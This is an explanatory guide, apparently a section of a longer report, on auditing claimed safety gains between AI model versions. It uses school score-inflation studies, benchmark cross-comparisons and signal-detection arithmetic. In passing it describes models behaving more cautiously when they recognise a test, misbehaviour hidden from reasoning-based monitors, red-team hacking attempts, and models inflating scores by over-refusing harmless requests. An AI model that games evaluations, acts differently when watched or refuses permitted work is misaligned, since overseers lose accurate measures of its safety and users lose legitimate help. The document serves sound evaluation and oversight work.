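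A fixed detector can favour one model, just as a fixed grader can. The developer should therefore test the detector on recordings of each model's misbehaviour that people have confirmed from the model's actions. The developer can then estimate each model's true total by dividing the number of correct flags by the share of these known cases that the detector catches. If the Codex monitor caught 80% of Sol's known cases and 60% of Astra's, the estimated totals would be 91 and 57, and the reduction would be 38% instead of 53%. The known cases need to include misbehaviour that the model didn't mention in its reasoning, or the estimate will still be too favourable.

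## Checking the gain on an independent test

An auditor can match the cases, keep the grader fixed and adjust for the mix, and still overestimate how much safer a model has become, because these checks all use the developer's own cases. The model may have improved on those cases and on little else. If it has become safer in general, it should also do at least somewhat better on a test that the developer didn't build and had no incentive to train for.

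### How a score can outgrow the skill

*Measuring Up* (Koretz, 2011) uses a vocabulary test to explain the problem. An examiner can't ask about every word, so they choose a small number that some applicants will know and others won't. The score is useful only as an estimate of an applicant's whole vocabulary. Suppose the examiner picks 40 words out of 10,000. An applicant who memorises 20 of the 40 gains 50 percentage points on the test but has learned only 0.2% of the 10,000 words.

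Education researchers call this score inflation, meaning that scores rise by more than the knowledge they are supposed to measure. Koretz (2005) explains in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* that choosing a test that closely follows the curriculum doesn't prevent it. Similarly, a safety test with prompts in every policy area is still a small sample of what users could ask, and a developer can train a model on requests very similar to those in the test.

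Score inflation doesn't require formal rewards. Koretz, Linn, Dunbar and Shepard first documented it in 1991, in a district where teachers felt strong pressure to raise scores but faced no concrete penalties. An AI developer about to launch a model may be in a similar position.

### Texas on two tests

*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared Texas's gains on its own test with its gains on the National Assessment. The state test affected school ratings and pupils' graduation, while the National Assessment had no consequences for either. It measured gains in standard deviations because a pass mark can be harder to reach on one test than on another.

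Between 1994 and 1998, white fourth-graders in Texas gained 0.31 standard deviations in reading on the state test but only 0.13 on the National Assessment. Black and Hispanic pupils gained even more on the state test, up to 0.49, but pupils of colour gained only 0.15 on the National Assessment. These national test gains were about the same as the whole country's. In fourth-grade maths, however, Texas gained 0.25 to 0.43 on the National Assessment, much more than the country did. The state test showed an even larger gain, so it exaggerated an improvement that was at least partly real.

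Klein and colleagues couldn't establish the cause, but they thought narrow test preparation was plausible. Texas published its questions after each test, and the next year's questions looked much the same. Excluding weak pupils could also have raised scores, but possibly on both tests, so it doesn't easily explain the difference between them.

They also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders at 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the pupils took the state test. Schools that did well on one of the three usually did well on the others, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.88. But a school's average on the state test had almost no relationship with its average on any of the three (−0.07 to 0.21). The 20 schools were all in one part of Texas and didn't represent the state.

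Lorence's *Texas TAAS Scores Revisited* used data on all eligible pupils in Texas and found moderate to high correlations between the state test and another standardised test. This is a good reason not to rely on the result from 20 schools. But the correlations don't show whether the gains were inflated. If coaching added ten points to every pupil's state test score, the correlation with the other test would stay the same.

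### Separating selection from coaching in Chicago

In 1996–97 Chicago began putting schools on probation for low reading scores and holding back pupils who failed tests in reading or maths. *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2002) found that by 2000 maths scores were about 0.30 standard deviations higher, and reading scores about 0.20 higher, than predicted from earlier trends and pupils' backgrounds.

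Selection was an obvious possible explanation for the gains, because schools had also placed more pupils in special education, where their scores often didn't count. Jacob used records that followed each pupil from year to year to adjust for earlier scores. He then added back pupils who were repeating a grade and pupils whose scores didn't count officially, and estimated scores for pupils who had none. The gains barely changed, so selection couldn't explain much of them.

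To check for coaching, he used a separate exam that Illinois gave to the same grades and that Chicago didn't use to decide its new penalties. Chicago's scores on this exam kept rising, but no faster than before the policy, so the extra gain on the city's test didn't carry over to it.

Jacob also compared groups of pupils who took identical versions of the city's test before and after the policy. In maths, the share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on basic skills such as computation, which made up much of the test, but by only 1.7 points on more complex skills such as estimation and problem-solving. In reading, it rose by 3.6 points on the first fifth of the questions and 6.7 points on the last fifth. Pupils seem to have concentrated for longer, which would raise their scores even if they read no better.

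A safety auditor can divide the work in the same way, using matched cases to remove the effect of selection and an independent test to check whether the improvement extends beyond familiar cases. The developer can also sort its prompts by how closely they resemble the training data and compare the gains across the groups. The nearest equivalent of extra effort is when a model recognises a test and behaves more cautiously than it would with real users. The auditor can detect this with an independent test only if the model doesn't recognise that test too.

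### When a smaller gain elsewhere is not inflation

Two tests can give different results because they cover different things. Jacob (2007), in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, re-examined Texas scores using results for individual questions. In fourth grade, differences in skills and question format explained why pupils improved more on the state test than on the National Assessment. Those differences didn't explain the gap in eighth grade, so inflation remains a more likely explanation there.

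Chance also matters, because the independent test may be the less precise one. The National Assessment typically tests about 1,750 pupils per state in each subject and grade, while state tests cover nearly everyone. For two-year trends between 2009 and 2024, reardon, Ho and Min (2026), in *Two Watches*, estimated the National Assessment's reliability, which is

reliability = variance of true trends / variance of observed trends

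The result was 0.49, so about half of the variation in the observed trends was error. A single state could easily have made real progress that did not show up on the National Assessment. But random errors tend to cancel out over many states, and on average state tests showed a gain 0.05 standard deviations larger every two years than the National Assessment did. This suggests a persistent upward bias, though not necessarily one caused by coaching.

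Real improvements do carry over to independent tests. Ho and Polikoff recommend checking state-test gains against lower-stakes exams. They cite a study which found that the accountability rules of the No Child Left Behind Act raised elementary maths scores on the National Assessment by around a quarter of a standard deviation.

The auditor should calculate the smallest gain the independent test could detect. Suppose the true safe response rate is 90% for the old model and 94% for the new one. If each model answers a separate set of 200 prompts, the margin of error on the difference is about 5.3 points, which is larger than the 4-point gain. With 2,000 prompts each, it is about 1.7 points. Giving both models the same prompts usually narrows the margin further.

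The auditor also needs to allow for differences in difficulty between the tests. If the share of safe responses rises from 80% to 90% on the developer's test and from 96% to 98% on an easier outside test, the share of unsafe responses has halved on both, even though the gain is ten points on the first and two on the second.

### Five harm benchmarks, crossed

*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) compared five safety benchmarks and found that they can differ even more than school exams do. All five take their harm categories from the usage policies of major AI companies, but each has its own prompts and its own scorer (a grading model, its instructions and a rule for what counts as unsafe).

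They tested 13 open models: four standard chat models, three that someone had altered to remove their refusals, and six fine-tuned versions, some of them for fields such as finance or medicine. Each model answered every prompt once, and all five scorers then graded the same answers. These are the approximate unsafe rates for answers to one benchmark's prompts, ForbiddenQuestions:

| Scorer | Share of answers scored unsafe |
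|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | 45% |
| HarmEval | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | 29% |
| JailbreakBench | 12% |

The ForbiddenQuestions scorer flags almost anything that resembles an answer, whereas the JailbreakBench scorer requires specific harmful details. With the prompts fixed, a model's unsafe rate varied across scorers with a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points. With the scorer fixed, it varied across prompt sets with a median standard deviation of 9.9 points. These figures describe typical spread, not shares of the total variation. The scorer had the larger effect for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive.

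To see whether the models' order changed too, they left out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer, which barely separates models. Google's Gemma 2 stayed among the three safest models in every remaining combination, and two of the models without refusals stayed among the four least safe. The order in the middle was much less stable, with one finance model moving across nine of the 13 positions. Successive models from one developer are often close together, so a small gain between them could easily disappear or reverse on another benchmark. An auditor should use at least two independent tests before deciding whether such a gain is real.

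Agreement also depended on the type of harm. The models' rankings on different benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.84 for fraud but only 0.29 for privacy. Privacy rankings correlated more strongly with rankings for other categories on the same benchmark, at 0.69 on average. Political campaigning and hate showed the same pattern. Many of the disputed prompts were borderline, such as questions about how someone could use surveillance cameras to obtain private information. If a developer reports a gain on privacy and an outside privacy test doesn't show one, the two tests may define the harm differently.

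An auditor can use a small version of this design to find out where a gain disappears. Both models answer the developer's prompts and the outside prompts, and both graders score all the answers. Here is a hypothetical result, with each gain in percentage points:

| | Developer's grader | Outside grader |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's prompts | +8 | +7 |
| Outside prompts | +2 | +1 |

Changing the grader removes one point of the gain, while changing the prompts removes six. The improvement is therefore mostly specific to the developer's prompts or the harms they cover. If the outside grader had cut the gain to two points on the developer's own prompts, the auditor would investigate the grader instead. The developer can keep its prompts private by running the outside grader itself and sharing only the verdicts.

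### Choosing an independent test

The test should cover harms similar to those in the developer's test, because good results on fraud are weak evidence of good results on self-harm. It should be hard enough that the old model fails some cases, but its cases should not be chosen because that model failed them.

The prompts should be unpublished and preferably different in style from the developer's, because new questions didn't prevent coaching in Texas if they looked like the old ones. An outside group that tests a model through the developer's service sends its prompts to the developer's servers, so it needs either new prompts each time or an agreement that the developer won't train on them. The grader should come from another organisation, and people should check a sample of its verdicts.

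Both models need the same configuration. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, its safeguards passed requests to Claude Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* says testers reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam. An outside test can trigger safeguards far more often than ordinary use, and its results may reflect the filters or the substitute model more than the new model. The tester should also run both models at the same time instead of reusing the old score, since the grader or the service may have changed.

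A test can also lose its independence over time. Jacob suggests that Chicago's schools may have treated the state exam as the important one before 1995. If they then stopped preparing for it, its scores could have understated their later progress. Similarly, once developers start advertising their results on an outside safety test, they have a reason to train for it, and auditors need a new test.

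### Outside tests of recent models

GPT-6 Astra resisted prompt injection better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both OpenAI's own test and Gray Swan's, so the direction of the gain carried over to an independent test. The size of the gain is less certain, because Gray Swan used attacks on which the models' results still differed, which could have widened the gap. Other gains may not carry over as well, since OpenAI's prompts chosen because models had failed on them were little better than chance at predicting whether disallowed content in real traffic would rise or fall.

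Anthropic reports several outside tests of Fable 5.1's resistance to misuse for hacking. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without obtaining a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, it obtained one with help from a second, less capable model. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker obtained useful information on none of 100 harmful questions and on two of 100 questions with both harmful and legitimate uses.

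These results are reassuring about Fable 5.1, but they don't measure a gain over Fable 5, because Anthropic gives no matching figures for the older model alongside them. Even if Fable 5 had also failed none of the 100 harmful questions, either model's true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. The results also can't be used to check Anthropic's own scores for harmful requests, because Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs tested the model with its safeguards on, while Anthropic ran its tests without the additional production safeguards.

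### The same check on harmless requests

A model can score better on almost any test of harmful requests, including an independent one, by refusing more of everything. In the benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed, the correlations between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones were as low as −0.77. An auditor should therefore also test both models on harmless requests, ideally ones that resemble the harmful requests in topic and wording.

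Psychologists have a standard way to separate better judgement from greater caution, which comes from signal detection theory. Applied to refusals, it is

separation = z(share of harmful requests refused) − z(share of harmless requests refused)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. Suppose an old model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, and a new model refuses 95% and 10%. The separation is 2.93 for both, so the new model is stricter but no better at telling the two kinds of request apart. If the new model had still refused only 5% of harmless requests, the separation would have risen to 3.29. The formula is an approximation because it assumes bell-shaped distributions and doesn't account for safe responses other than refusals.

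In Anthropic's tests on the API, Fable 5.1 had both a lower safe response rate and a lower over-refusal rate than Fable 5. For every 10,000 requests of each kind, it gave 227 more unsafe responses and refused one fewer harmless request. A reader who saw only the over-refusal rates would think Fable 5.1 was slightly better. Fable 5 already refused almost no harmless requests in this test, so the test was too easy to show any real benefit from a less cautious model. Fable 5's API scores also seem to date from June, so changes to the test could account for part of the difference.

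On claude.ai, over-refusals fell from 0.59% to 0.34% while the safe response rate stayed at about 99.5%. If we count safe responses as refusals, the separation rises from about 5.1 to 5.3, so Fable 5.1 improved slightly in this configuration.

Filters need the same check, because they may block a harmless request that the model would answer. Anthropic used a language model to pick out purely defensive work from a sample of past cybersecurity traffic, and found that Fable 5.1's filters blocked significantly less of it than Fable 5's, but still more than Opus 5's.

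### Reading the results together

The table gives the most likely explanation for each combination of results if over-refusal has not risen. If over-refusal has risen, the auditor should first check whether greater strictness explains the gain. "Flat" means no clear change on a test large enough to detect one.

| Developer's reported score | Both models on the same cases | Independent test | Most likely explanation |
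|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Flat | Flat | The cases or the grader changed, and the model is about as safe as before |
| Up | Up | Flat | The model improved only on cases like these, the developer chose cases that the old model had failed, or the outside test covers different harms |
| Up | Flat | Up | The model is safer, but the shared cases were too easy to show it |
| Flat | Up | Flat | A harder test hid an improvement that may be narrow |
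| Flat | Up | Up | A harder test or a stricter grader hid a real improvement |
| Up | Up | Up by less | The model is safer, but the reported gain may overstate how much |
| Up | Up | Up by about as much | The model is safer across a range of cases, and the reported gain is a fair estimate |
| Up | Up | Down | The model improved on some harms and got worse on others, so the auditor should compare each category |
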